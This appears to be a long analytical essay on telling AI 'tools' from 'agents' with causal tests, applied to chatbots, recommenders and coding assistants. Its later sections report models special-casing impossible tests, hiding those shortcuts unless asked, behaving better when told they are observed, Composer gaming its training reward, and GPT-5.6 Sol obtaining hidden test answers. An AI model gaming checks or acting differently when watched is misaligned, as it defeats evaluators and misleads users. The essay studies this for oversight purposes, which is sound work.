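The rival explanation, that the chatbot is only predicting text, has the opposite weakness, because it fits almost anything. Shanahan applies it even to trained assistants. He imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public loves and half hates. A raw text predictor asked to complete a sentence about Frump might produce a compliment or a crude insult. If raters have favoured neutral replies, the trained version will call him a well-known politician. Shanahan still considers the trained version a model of likely words, skewed slightly towards those that users and raters would approve of.

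But raters' approval is an outcome, and a system that selects its words for their effect on approval would be an agent under the definition used here. Calling the result a skewed distribution describes the mechanism but leaves open whether the skew amounts to a goal, so the same assistant could be both a skewed distribution and an agent.

Another version of the rival explanation is that the network plays a character. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes chatbots as successors to Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit, agents that listeners know are fictional. Just as a novelist can write a murderer's lines without wanting anyone dead, a network may be able to write a salesman's lines without pursuing sales.

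Either explanation can be made to fit nearly any transcript after the fact. If a chatbot begs a user not to leave, one can say that people often write such things, or that the network is playing a needy character. A tester therefore has to write down what each explanation predicts before reading the conversations.

### Libraries, librarians and quasi-agents

Shanahan advises caution about the words we use for language models. Saying that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park does no harm because nobody takes it literally, but people are more likely to take such shorthand literally when it describes a language model. He compares Bob, who tells Alice that Burundi is south of Rwanda, with a simple chatbot that gives her the same answer. Bob knows that Alice is listening, what she wants to find out, and that his reply will affect her beliefs. According to Shanahan, the chatbot knows none of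 this and has no intention to communicate, even if one adopts the intentional stance towards it.

He was writing in 2022 and early 2023 about simple question-answering systems, and he says that a system based on a language model might in principle deserve to be described in terms of beliefs and intentions. His standard is also stricter than a classifier needs, because it requires that a system can check its statements against a world it shares with other speakers. A recommender trained on retention could never do that, but it can still choose videos for their effect on whether people return.

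Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give the most careful argument for going further than Shanahan. They begin by defending the opposing view, which they call bibliotechnism, that language models transmit human writing as libraries and photocopiers do. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because its words trace back to an author who meant him, even if the page fell into the machine by accident. New sentences can also inherit their meaning from human text. A program that replaces one name with another might produce the sentence "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful because the program copies its words from human text and preserves the grammar. Language models similarly preserve a broader property, intelligibility. They produce new intelligible text from the intelligible text they were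 trained on, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

The difficulty comes from names that a model invents. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plainly Robespierre, but presumably nobody had called him Marion Starlight before, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from the training text.

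A human might still supply the connection, and Lederman and Mahowald consider several candidates. The raters probably don't, since the two expect that models trained without them could do the task too. The developers' intentions don't seem necessary, because the same network's words would seem just as meaningful if it had been built for another purpose. The user's intentions don't seem necessary either, because a randomly generated prompt identical to theirs would work just as well. Lederman and Mahowald find the reader the most promising candidate, but a reader can also make sense of meaningless marks that the wind has left in sand.

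A simpler explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. Whether this counts as evidence of a real intention depends on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. Roughly, behaviour is well explained when the explanation is much simpler than the alternatives and still predicts accurately across many hypothetical circumstances. An explanation from cell biology might predict that someone will buy coffee, but it would be far more complicated than "she wants coffee".

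Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that language models have these attitudes. They offer a couple of examples, not a systematic experiment, and in one they assume that a model would succeed at naming parts of a picture it has just drawn from text characters. The intention in question is also very small. A model can fulfil an intention to call Robespierre "Marion Starlight" entirely within its own text, so the case provides little evidence about whether the model chooses its words for their effect on the reader.

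Lederman and Mahowald start from the apparent meaning of a language model's outputs and conclude that it has intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in the opposite direction in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They hold that literal meaning requires certain intentions, that language models cannot plausibly have them, and that the models' outputs therefore mean nothing. Which argument is more convincing depends on whether the reader is more confident that the Starlight text refers to Robespierre or that a language model has no intentions, and neither belief rests on an experiment.

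Farrell and colleagues reject the view that language models are agents. They compare these models with markets, which compress many facts about production into a price, and with bureaucracies, which compress people into categories. On their account, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's replies. Two of the four repeat the view in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) and call it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

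This account explains well where a chatbot's words come from, but not what a particular product does with them. Even its comparison with bureaucracies leaves room for goal-directedness, since a tax office redesigns its forms when people find a way round them. If a company puts a language model into a product and tells it to sell shoes, the model may remain a summary of human culture while the product adjusts its replies to sell more shoes.

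More recent philosophical work mostly tries to specify how much a useful description commits its user to. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, calls chatbots "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that a quasi-belief is defined the way interpretationists define belief. Chalmers offers the definition as a stipulation, however, so people can use it without agreeing on what real belief is. This also answers much of DeVita's worry, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, that interpretationism ascribes mental states to artificial systems too freely, since a quasi-belief was never supposed to be a mental state in the full sense. Chalmers attaches the quasi-agent to a single conversation and its memory, not to the network. This helps a tester because the same network may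 pursue different goals in different conversations, such as selling shoes in one and advising against them in another.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply to the claim that a system trained to predict words does nothing else. They argue that representing the world can help a system predict the next word, and they cite networks trained on the board game Othello that appear to keep an internal record of the board. They also report contrary evidence, noting that some researchers think such a network relies on thousands of separate one-step rules. That would make it look less like a system that uses a picture of the board to pursue a goal. Even a clear internal picture would not show what goal the network pursues, just as a causal model does not.

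In *What are large language models doing*, Frankish (2024) replaces the question of whether a chatbot understands with a better one for classification, which is whether it converses for reasons, as people do. People answer a question because they want to achieve something by answering it. The causal test can check whether a chatbot does the same.

### A shopping assistant with something to sell

In this invented experiment, a shop's chatbot answers customers who ask whether to buy a certain item. Its standing instruction is to increase sales. In 100 conversations, the tester adds a note saying the customer will decide after reading the advice. In another 100, the note says the order is already final and the advice cannot affect it. The tester then repeats both conditions without the sales instruction. Someone who cannot see the instructions or the notes records whether each reply recommends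 buying.

| Instruction | Advice affects the sale | Advice cannot affect the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Increase sales | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| No sales instruction | 41 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

With the instruction in place, the difference is 0.30, and its standard error is

> √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 100) ≈ 0.07

A difference more than four times its standard error is very unlikely to be due to chance. Without the instruction, the difference is 0.01. The gap between the two differences is 0.29, with a standard error of about 0.10, so the evidence that the instruction is responsible is somewhat weaker but still fairly strong.

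When the assistant is told to increase sales but its advice can't change the order, its recommendations fall to 40, the level of an assistant with no sales instruction. This rules out the explanation that the words "increase sales" simply cause the assistant to write like an advertisement, because the instruction is still there. The conversations without the sales instruction rule out another explanation, that a note about a final order makes the assistant less likely to recommend anything.

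The same figures can be used to compare two hypotheses, as in the intentional-stance test. The rival hypothesis is that the sales instruction produces a recommendation 55% of the time, regardless of what the advice can achieve. The goal hypothesis, with rates of 70% and 40%, makes the 200 instructed replies about 10,000 times as probable. Some of that advantage comes from having two adjustable rates instead of one, but the goal hypothesis would still be well ahead after a reasonable penalty for the extra rate.

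A sceptic could also suggest that the assistant took the note about the final order as a hint that its instruction no longer applied. The tester can check this by reversing the effect of the advice instead of removing it, for example by telling the assistant that the customer reliably does the opposite of what shop assistants suggest. An assistant pursuing sales should then recommend buying in fewer than 40 conversations, while one that had only taken the earlier note as a hint would have no reason to go below 40.

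Role-play is harder to exclude, since real salespeople also stop their pitch once the customer has paid. The tester should therefore try a route to the sale that salespeople never use. For example, the shop's website might give free delivery whenever a reply mentions the returns policy, and free delivery makes people buy. If the assistant starts mentioning returns, but only when it has the sales instruction, the goal predicts its behaviour better than ordinary sales talk, which doesn't predict it at all. A defender of the role-play view can answer that the network is playing an exceptionally resourceful salesperson, but that explanation also gives the character a goal and works out what would achieve it, so it no longer competes with the goal hypothesis. For classifying the deployed system, it doesn't matter whether the goal belongs to the network or to the character, because customers deal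 with the character.

The role-play view helps predict how far the goal extends. If selling is part of a role that the instruction creates, it should stop when the company removes the instruction, and in this experiment it does. The figures of 41 and 40 give no sign that the assistant cares about sales independently of the instruction, so the experiment supports only the claim that it pursues an assigned goal.

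This result doesn't prove that the chatbot has no unassigned interest in sales. With 100 conversations in each condition, the 95% interval for that difference of 0.01 runs from about −0.13 to 0.15, so the test could have missed a moderate standing tendency to sell. With 2,000 conversations in each condition, the margin would be about 0.03 either way.

### Goals that take a whole conversation

The shopping experiment covers one reply at a time, but many outcomes depend on a sequence of replies. In another invented case, a travel assistant can suggest a hotel immediately, which the user books with probability 0.3, or first ask what the trip is for and then suggest a hotel, which the user books with probability 0.5. If raters judge each reply separately and prefer a suggestion to a question, training will favour suggesting immediately, although asking first leads to more bookings.

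Hong, Levine and Dragan argued in *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (2023) that ordinary training on examples, or on ratings of single replies, had not taught the language models of their time to optimise the outcome of a conversation over several turns, as a teacher does in finding out what a student has misunderstood. That description no longer holds for language models in general. Their own paper used reinforcement learning on imagined conversations, written by a language model, to train a dialogue system for the final result. *CollabLLM* (2025), by Wu, Galley and colleagues, applies a related idea to assistants. It simulates how a conversation might continue after each candidate reply, and rewards the reply for its estimated contribution to the whole conversation.

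As with a recommender, an auditor should ask what period the reward covered and then test whether the assistant acts on the incentive. For the travel assistant, the tester can say that the hotel has only one room left. The user's answer can then no longer improve the suggestion, so an assistant that was asking questions to help with the booking should stop asking.

There is now strong evidence that text alone can change what people do, so a product that only writes text isn't necessarily harmless. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

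Persuasive ability still does not show that a chatbot has a goal. A charity's leaflet can raise a great deal of money without having one. A chatbot might persuade people because it knows many relevant facts and explains them clearly, and it might produce the same text even if nobody's mind could change. Goal-directedness depends on whether the system chose its words because of their effect on people. A chatbot could also have the goal of persuading people and fail, trying every argument it has and convincing no one.

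To show that the system has a goal as well as the ability, a tester would have to repeat something like the shopping experiment with donations. The tester could tell the system that the listener has already given the most they can, or that this listener gives more after hearing the case against the charity, and see whether its arguments change. If they do, and the system was told to raise money, the result is again evidence of an assigned goal. A chatbot that steered unrelated conversations towards donations without being told to would be much stronger evidence of a goal of its own.

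### Three verdicts

The pretrained text predictor is a tool with respect to its effects on users. It learned to predict texts that people had already written, so its predictions could not change those texts, and this training could not favour an output for its effect on a reader. This classification applies to the predictor with an ordinary prompt. If the prompt is the opening of a script about a determined salesman, the predictor may produce lines that change depending on what would close the sale, so that combination should be tested as an instructed system.

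The trained assistant is a tool with respect to sales, as far as the invented figures of 41 and 40 can show. Approval needs a separate test, because the training favoured replies that raters liked. The assistant may have learned to pursue approval, or it may only have picked up habits that raters rewarded, such as politeness and praise. To find out, a tester could submit a weak poem in several conversations, saying in some that the poet will rate the reply and in others that the poet has already submitted a rating but will still read the reply. If the assistant praises the poem less when the rating is already fixed, that would suggest it was pursuing the rating, since the poet's feelings are at stake in both cases. Until someone has run such a test, the verdict on approval should stay open. If the company also keeps retraining the assistant on users' ratings of its own replies, as a recommender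 learns from clicks on its own choices, the whole product is an agent with respect to those ratings.

If the instructed assistant passes the controls in the shopping experiment, it is an agent with respect to the outcome in its instruction, but only while the instruction is in place. A company can therefore turn a chatbot from a tool into an agent by adding one sentence to its standing instructions, without changing its weights or output channel. A chatbot's specification sheet should list changes to these instructions among the events that require a new test.

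## Classifying a coding assistant

Two coding products can run on the same language model and still be classified differently. One completes the line a programmer is typing. The other edits files, runs the project's tests (short programs that check whether the code gives the right answers) and repeats until they pass.

### Completing a line and finishing a task

GitHub Copilot's inline suggestion feature is a line completer. According to GitHub's *Application card*, the software sends a language model the code around the cursor and other context, such as snippets from open files. The model predicts the programmer's next edit, which may be the rest of the line, a new block of code or a change elsewhere in the project. The editor displays the prediction, and the code changes only if the programmer accepts it.

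Anthropic's Claude Code is an autonomous assistant. It is a scaffold that lets a Claude model search a project, edit its files and run any command that the user could run. Anthropic describes its work as a loop of gathering context, acting and checking the result. If the user types "fix the failing tests", Claude Code might:

1. run the tests to see which ones fail
2. read the error messages
3. search for the relevant files
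4. read them
5. edit them
6. run the tests again

If a test still fails, the new error message goes back to the model, which selects what to try next. GitHub uses models fine-tuned for predicting edits, so these two products might not share a model. But a company could build both kinds of product on the same weights.

How closely a person supervises Claude Code depends on its permission mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six:

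| Mode | What Claude Code does without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files |
| Accept edits | Reads and edits files, and runs common file commands |
| Plan | Reads files and runs exploratory commands that a second model approves, but edits nothing until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Everything, while a second model checks for risky actions |
| Don't ask | Only what the user has approved in advance |
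| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, without those checks |

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code asked permission by default before every file edit and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic has since made interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode, while warning that it "does not guarantee safety".

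In auto mode, Claude Code acts unattended. In Manual mode its edits need approval, but strictly speaking so do the line completer's, because the editor inserts a suggestion only when the programmer presses a key. Sorting by output channel therefore gives Claude Code in Manual mode the same grade as the line completer, although only Claude Code receives feedback on what its edits did.

### Why code suits the formal tests

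A software project is a folder of files, so a tester can copy it and start every run from the same point. Claude Code can also fork a session, which copies the conversation so far into a new one, so two runs can share a history and differ only in what happens next. Copies of the project also let the tester run other policies in the same environment, as MEG requires.

Outcomes are easy to record. A test passes or fails, and Claude Code saves every message, command and result in a file on the user's machine. The tester should keep a separate record, since the assistant can run commands on that machine and could alter the file.

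Changing the consequences of an action is also easy. The tester can alter the answer that a test expects, change what a command does, or change who decides whether the work is acceptable. Doing the same to a recommender could take weeks of retraining on real viewers.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the code editor company Cursor trains its autonomous assistant, Composer. They say that developers can simulate coding much more faithfully than domains such as robotics, but that the user is much harder to simulate than the computer. Results from a copied project are therefore more reliable for the target "the tests pass" than for "the user is satisfied". The tester also needs to build stand-ins for remote systems. Claude Code, for example, can undo its edits to files but not its changes to a remote database.

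### Applying the tests to both products

For the line completer, the rival explanation is that it writes whatever usually comes next. Most published code works, so this explanation usually predicts the same line as the goal of producing working software. The tester can distinguish the two by giving the completer files that contain the same mistake three times, followed by a place where a programmer might make it again. Suppose the completer repeats the mistake in 64 of 100 files and writes a correct line in the other 36. The rival explanation predicts more of these lines than the goal does, so the completer is a tool with respect to working software.

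The same files can show whether the model was able to do better. If it corrects the line in 90 of the 100 files when asked, and random edits almost never work, its capability-adjusted goal-directedness towards working software is about 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.40. The model has most of the ability it needs, but often doesn't use that ability when completing lines.

The rival explanation for the autonomous assistant is a fixed routine, such as editing whichever file the error message names. In another invented test, the fault is in one of four files, and the error message names one of the other three. Over 100 runs, the last file that the assistant edits is the faulty one 85 times, the named one 12 times and another one 3 times. Treating that last choice as a single decision, MEG for the goal of passing the tests is

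> 0.85 ln 0.85 + 0.15 ln 0.05 + ln 4 ≈ 0.80

out of a possible 1.39. The same calculation gives the routine a score of only 0.05, so the goal predicts the assistant's behaviour much better.

The causal test clearly classifies a line completer with a fixed model as a tool. The completer never receives the results of running the code, so its suggestions stay the same no matter how the tester changes the effects of running it. Normally, a tester should check whether information about a change reached the system before calling it a tool. Here the classification holds because the deployed product is built without any way to receive that information. The autonomous assistant does receive the results, and it edits the code differently when the tester changes the answer that a test expects.

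### When users' choices retrain the line completer

A retraining loop can change the line completer's verdict. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post written with two colleagues, explains how Cursor trains its line completer on users' responses. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

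> 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The completer therefore does best by making a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the responses for the next round of training. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

The whole product is an agent with respect to acceptance, because the reward depends on how users respond to the completer's own suggestions. If users began rejecting long suggestions, later versions would make fewer of them. The product is still a tool with respect to working software, since an accepted line earns the same reward even if it later crashes the program.

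Jain also cites a 2022 analysis that found GitHub Copilot used a separate small model to hide suggestions that scored below 15%. Jain guesses that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. If GitHub trained that filter on past records, it resembled a click predictor with a sorting rule and would count as a tool for the same reason.

### The test score or working software

Code that works usually passes its tests, so the results above do not show whether the autonomous assistant's goal is to write working code or to pass tests. In a hypothetical experiment that can separate these goals, the tester writes 100 tasks, each with a specification, a few visible tests that check only part of it, and hidden tests that check the rest. The assistant could write code that works only for the inputs in the visible tests, for example by storing the expected answers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026)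 calls this "visible-test overfitting" and describes an assistant that built a program's logic around the settings used in one visible test.

The tester tells the assistant what will decide whether its work is accepted, and runs all 100 tasks under each rule.

| What decides acceptance | Code that only satisfies the visible tests |
|---|---|
| Passing the visible tests | 18 of 100 |
| A review against the specification | 3 of 100 |

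The difference is 0.15, and treating the two sets of runs as independent, its standard error is

> √(0.18 × 0.82 / 100 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 100) ≈ 0.04

An assistant that pursued only working software would do about equally well under both rules. So would one that wrote narrow code out of habit or because it couldn't do better, since the tasks are the same. The difference suggests that in about 15 of the tasks the assistant could have written a more general solution but didn't, because passing the visible tests was enough. The assistant also appears to pursue the test score as a means to acceptance, because it mostly stops writing code just for the tests when they no longer decide the outcome.

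The other 82 tasks under the first rule are harder to interpret because a real solution also passes the visible tests. The assistant may have been aiming for working software, or it may have written a real solution because that was the easiest way to pass.

Announcing the rule may also change the assistant's behavior regardless of the review's consequences, because the words "a review against the specification" may remind it what the user wants or make cheating seem less acceptable. A control should therefore let the assistant discover the rule for itself. The tester gives it a series of tasks in one session and reports only whether each piece of work was accepted. Acceptance depends on the visible tests in half the sessions and on the hidden tests in the other half. If code that passes only the visible tests becomes rarer as a session goes on, but only in sessions where acceptance depends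 on the hidden tests, the assistant is responding to consequences.

This control needs long sessions. If the assistant writes such code in 18% of tasks, it has a 14% chance of writing none in the first ten. It would then have no relevant rejection to learn from.

### Tasks with no honest solution

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran an experiment similar to the invented one, using programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, because either one test required a wrong answer or the tests contradicted each other. The models worked in a scaffold where they could read and edit files, run commands and submit their code up to three times.

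Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks, compared with 5 of 180 for Opus 5.5 and 2 of 120 for Haiku 5.5. In every case, the model had fitted its code to the wrong answer that the test expected. All these passes came from tasks with a single wrong test. Sonnet passed 39 of its 90 tasks of this kind, or 43%.

Any model that can write ordinary code can probably write such a special case. If so, a model that pursued only the test score would pass nearly all the tasks with a single wrong test, and capability-adjusted goal-directedness towards the score was about 0.43 for Sonnet, 0.06 for Opus and 0.03 for Haiku. Low goal-directedness towards the test score is desirable here. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles depend on partial goal-directedness, since it is good to make money but not by fraud.

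Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's standing instructions and repeated 60 of the tasks.

| Added sentence | Cheats in 60 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| Do not special-case the tests | 1 |

Sonnet passed as many of the original, solvable tasks as before, so the sentences had not simply made it less capable. But the results do not show that it was responding to the consequences of a review. Passing the tests still ended the task in every condition, and a sentence about recording worked as well as one about a human reviewer. The direct instruction, which announced no consequence, worked best. The sentences may have acted mainly as reminders of what users want, so the control with an undisclosed rule is important.

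The cheating does not seem to be a simple response to repeated failure. In 16 of 55 cheats, the model wrote the special case into its first attempt, before running any tests, and the number of failures in a row did not distinguish cheats from other runs. When Ghosh asked for a final report, all 55 reports named the special case, but Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats without being asked. This fits a model that pursues the test score better than one that deceives users to win their approval. *Truthgate* is a single-author preprint, though, and these results cover one company's models on one set of short tasks.

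### Exploits in training and evaluation

Developers often reward coding models for passing tests, which encourages such shortcuts. Cursor trained its model Composer 2.5 partly on projects from which a feature had been removed. The model had to rebuild the feature, and its reward was based on the tests. Cursor reports that training on many such tasks can lead a model to exploit the reward in unexpected ways.

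Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from a version of Composer that Cursor retrained on users' responses. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, and Composer learned to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail. Cursor then began counting those examples as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. It made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor changed the reward. Both cases resemble unplanned causal tests, and suggest that the product with its retraining loop is an agent with respect to its reward. They are weaker evidence than a planned test because Cursor reports no comparison with an unchanged copy.

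Exploits also make it harder to measure what a model can do. In June, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counted exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies as cheating. In some attempts, for example, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

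| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR warns that none of these figures is a robust measurement. The usual rule of counting cheats as failures may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheats as successes credits it with work it did not do, and leaving them out discards data from several of the most informative long tasks. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

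A high rate of cheating is evidence that the model pursues the score more than the assigned task. It can also push capability-adjusted goal-directedness above 1, and so can finding a ready-made answer.

### Scaffold, length and supervision

METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A scaffold can also select for the test score directly. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares three strategies for repeatedly improving a program on 30 large programming tasks. One keeps refining the latest version. The other two use the visible test scores to decide which version to keep or develop. Those two favour a high score even if the model itself pursues working software, much as automatic comparison between versions can favour recommenders that raise the next day's clicks.

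Zhao and colleagues wrote visible tests for individual features and hidden tests for combinations of the same features. For a database program, separate visible tests might cover sorting records and joining tables, while a hidden test might require both at once. They measured the gap by subtracting the share of hidden tests passed from the share of visible tests passed. With Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points under all three strategies. With OpenAI's Codex, it was largest when the scaffold kept the version with the best visible score. OpenCode, an open-source assistant, did better under that strategy than under one that explored several branches, so no strategy was best for every product.

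The gap also grew with the size of the program. Among the runs with the largest gaps, it rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines, and some programs over 25,000 lines had gaps of 100 points. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole gap between visible and hidden test results to exploitation of the tests, but exploitation probably explains only part of it. An assistant that honestly tries to build a large program but cannot make the parts work together will also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Weaker models had larger gaps, as would be expected if this were happening. Some cases are clearly exploitation, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the tests. To find out how much of the rest is exploitation,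 a tester could give each assistant a separate task of connecting parts that already work.

Long tasks may also change the assistant's goal less visibly. When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions can get lost. The tests remain in the project's files. An assistant could therefore lose part of the user's specification while still seeing every failed test, and its goal could gradually shift from producing working software to passing the tests. A tester can check for this by putting an important requirement only in the first message and comparing short sessions with long ones.

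Supervision also affects the test. In Manual mode, a programmer can reject a special case before it enters the project, and the assistant may adapt to that feedback. Its target might then shift towards that programmer's approval. In auto mode, the second model checks for actions that go beyond the request, affect unfamiliar systems or seem to follow hostile instructions, so it would probably allow a special case in one of the project's own files. The tester should therefore run the experiment in the mode that most users use.

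### Verdicts and what would make them lapse

| Product | Verdict | Changes that require a new test |
|---|---|---|
| Line completer with a fixed model | Tool with respect to acceptance, passing tests and working software | Retraining on users' responses; access to test results; a setting that applies edits without asking |
| Line completer retrained on acceptance | Agent with respect to acceptance; tool with respect to passing tests and working software | A reward for something later, such as code that stays in the project |
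| Autonomous assistant with an instruction to make the tests pass | Agent with respect to passing the tests while the instruction is in place; open with respect to working software until the acceptance experiment has been run | A new model, scaffold, standing instruction or default permission mode; a retraining loop; much longer tasks |

Switching models is less likely to change the classification of the line completer than that of the autonomous assistant. GitHub sometimes lets users switch the model behind its inline suggestions. The new model may write better or worse code, but it still gets no feedback on whether the code works, so the classification should stay the same. Claude Code users can also switch models with a short command. In Ghosh's experiment, Sonnet cheated nearly eight times as often as Opus in the same scaffold, so a result for one model is weak evidence about the other.

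Yearly tests would be far too infrequent for a product like Composer, which Cursor can update as often as every five hours. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor already runs each new version through a set of evaluations before releasing it. Cursor could add a few dozen tasks with no honest solution and stop a release if the rate of cheating rises. Cost should not be an obstacle, since Ghosh spent about $318 on model use for the whole project.

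## Whether the verdicts track risk better than the output channel

An autonomous coding assistant needs more supervision than a line completer under either scheme, because it both takes actions and pursues a goal. The choice of scheme matters when the two disagree, as they do about a recommender trained on retention and the nightly deletion script. An inspector with time to check only one of those two systems needs to know whether taking actions or pursuing a goal is more closely associated with harm.

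For a verdict to track risk, systems classified as agents must cause harm more often than those classified as tools. But many agents can also act directly, which could explain the difference, and an inspector can usually check that in minutes by reading a system's permissions. The verdict therefore adds information about risk only if agents cause harm more often than tools with the same output channel.

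To check this, testers also have to record a final verdict on each system before anyone knows which systems caused harm, since people readily see a purpose behind an accident. They have to count the same kinds of incident for every system over the same length of time. They should also count serious incidents separately, because a simple total gives a lost temporary file the same weight as a break-in at another company.

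### Two hundred invented deployments

In this invented case, a regulator follows 200 deployments for a year. Half can act directly in other software, and the rest can only produce text. Testers classify each one as an agent or a tool before the year starts.

| Output channel | Agents with incidents | Tools with incidents | All systems with incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts directly | 17 of 50 (34%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
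| Limited to text | 1 of 10 (10%) | 3 of 90 (3%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| Both | 18 of 60 (30%) | 6 of 140 (4%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |

Systems that act have incidents five times as often as systems limited to text (20% against 4%). The incident rate for agents is seven times that for tools (30% against about 4%). On these totals, the verdict looks like a slightly better guide to risk than the output channel.

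The totals are misleading, though, because the two properties overlap. Of the 60 agents, 50 can act directly, so part of their high rate may come from their access. Suppose the verdict made no difference, and every acting system had a 20% chance of an incident and every text system a 4% chance. The agents' rate would still be

> (50 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.04) / 60 ≈ 17%

and the tools' rate would be about 10%. A worthless verdict would appear to nearly double the risk.

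Comparing systems within one channel removes the overlap. Among systems that act, the incident rates are 34% for agents and 6% for tools. The difference of 28 percentage points has a standard error of about 7 points, so the verdict clearly adds information. Among text systems the rates are 10% and 3%, but the agents' rate comes from a single incident. If the four text incidents were assigned to those systems at random, at least one would fall on an agent 35% of the time. The table therefore doesn't settle whether the verdict helps with text systems, where an alternative to the output channel would be most useful.

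A regulator could use the table to decide which systems to supervise.

| Systems supervised | How many | Incidents among them, of 24 | Systems to test for goals first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that act directly | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| All agents | 60 | 18 | 200 |
| Agents that act directly | 50 | 17 | 100 |

The last row combines the rules. The regulator checks every system's permissions, then tests for goals only where the system can act. This is cheaper than supervising all 100 acting systems if testing a system costs less than half as much as supervising it for the year. However, three incidents occur among acting tools that nobody is supervising.

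All of this assumes the verdicts are right. If the testers misclassify a fifth of the acting agents and a fifth of the acting tools, and their mistakes are unrelated to the incidents, the incident rate falls from 34% to about 28% among systems they call agents and rises from 6% to about 12% among those they call tools. Permissions are easier to classify correctly, so a real comparison would tend to favour the output channel even if goals mattered just as much.

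### What the output channel shows and misses

The best argument for sorting systems by output channel is that the channel limits the direct harm a system can do, whatever its goals. A chatbot with no connection to a hospital's database can't delete the records in it. That remains true if the chatbot has a hidden goal, if the testers chose the wrong target, or if the model later changes. A verdict of "tool" can't guarantee this, because it is a prediction about behaviour.

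The channel also determines how much time people have to intervene. Kolt argues that monitoring and enforcement might not work well on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. A person who must approve an action can stop it before it happens, but when the system acts unattended, monitoring may only reveal what has already gone wrong.

A narrow output channel does not limit the harm a system can do by influencing people. A recommender can change what its viewers like, and a chatbot can talk people into giving money. The five grades of output channel also don't record how much thought a person gives to each approval. In a hypothetical office, an assistant asks its user to approve 200 commands a day, and the user clicks "yes" to all of them but reads only 20. The settings put the assistant in the grade for actions that need approval, but nine in ten of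 its actions are in effect unattended.

The channel may also be wider than its designers believe. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a simulated company network it had built with a security firm. The models were supposed to break into the outer machines before they could reach the protected ones, but according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a misconfigured router let a model skip that step. Inspectors who read the permission settings learn what a system is meant to be able to do, which may differ from what it can do even when specialists built the network.

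### What goal-directedness shows and misses

Goal-directedness matters most after somebody has tried to prevent harm. Suppose, in another invented case, that two systems each wipe important files from a shared disk in 10 of 100 runs. The tool does it through a faulty clean-up command, and the agent uses the same command because it has been instructed to free up space and the command works. The company then blocks the command. The tool's incidents fall to zero, but the agent finds another way to delete files and still wipes important ones in 7 of 100 runs. Because the two systems had the same incident rate and the same permissions before the block, the company could have predicted only from the verdict that the block would not stop the agent.

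This is how the argument that many goals make the same means useful applies in practice. A list of forbidden actions covers only the routes to harm that its writers thought of. A system that selects actions for their effects may find a route they missed, and may keep looking after its first few attempts fail.

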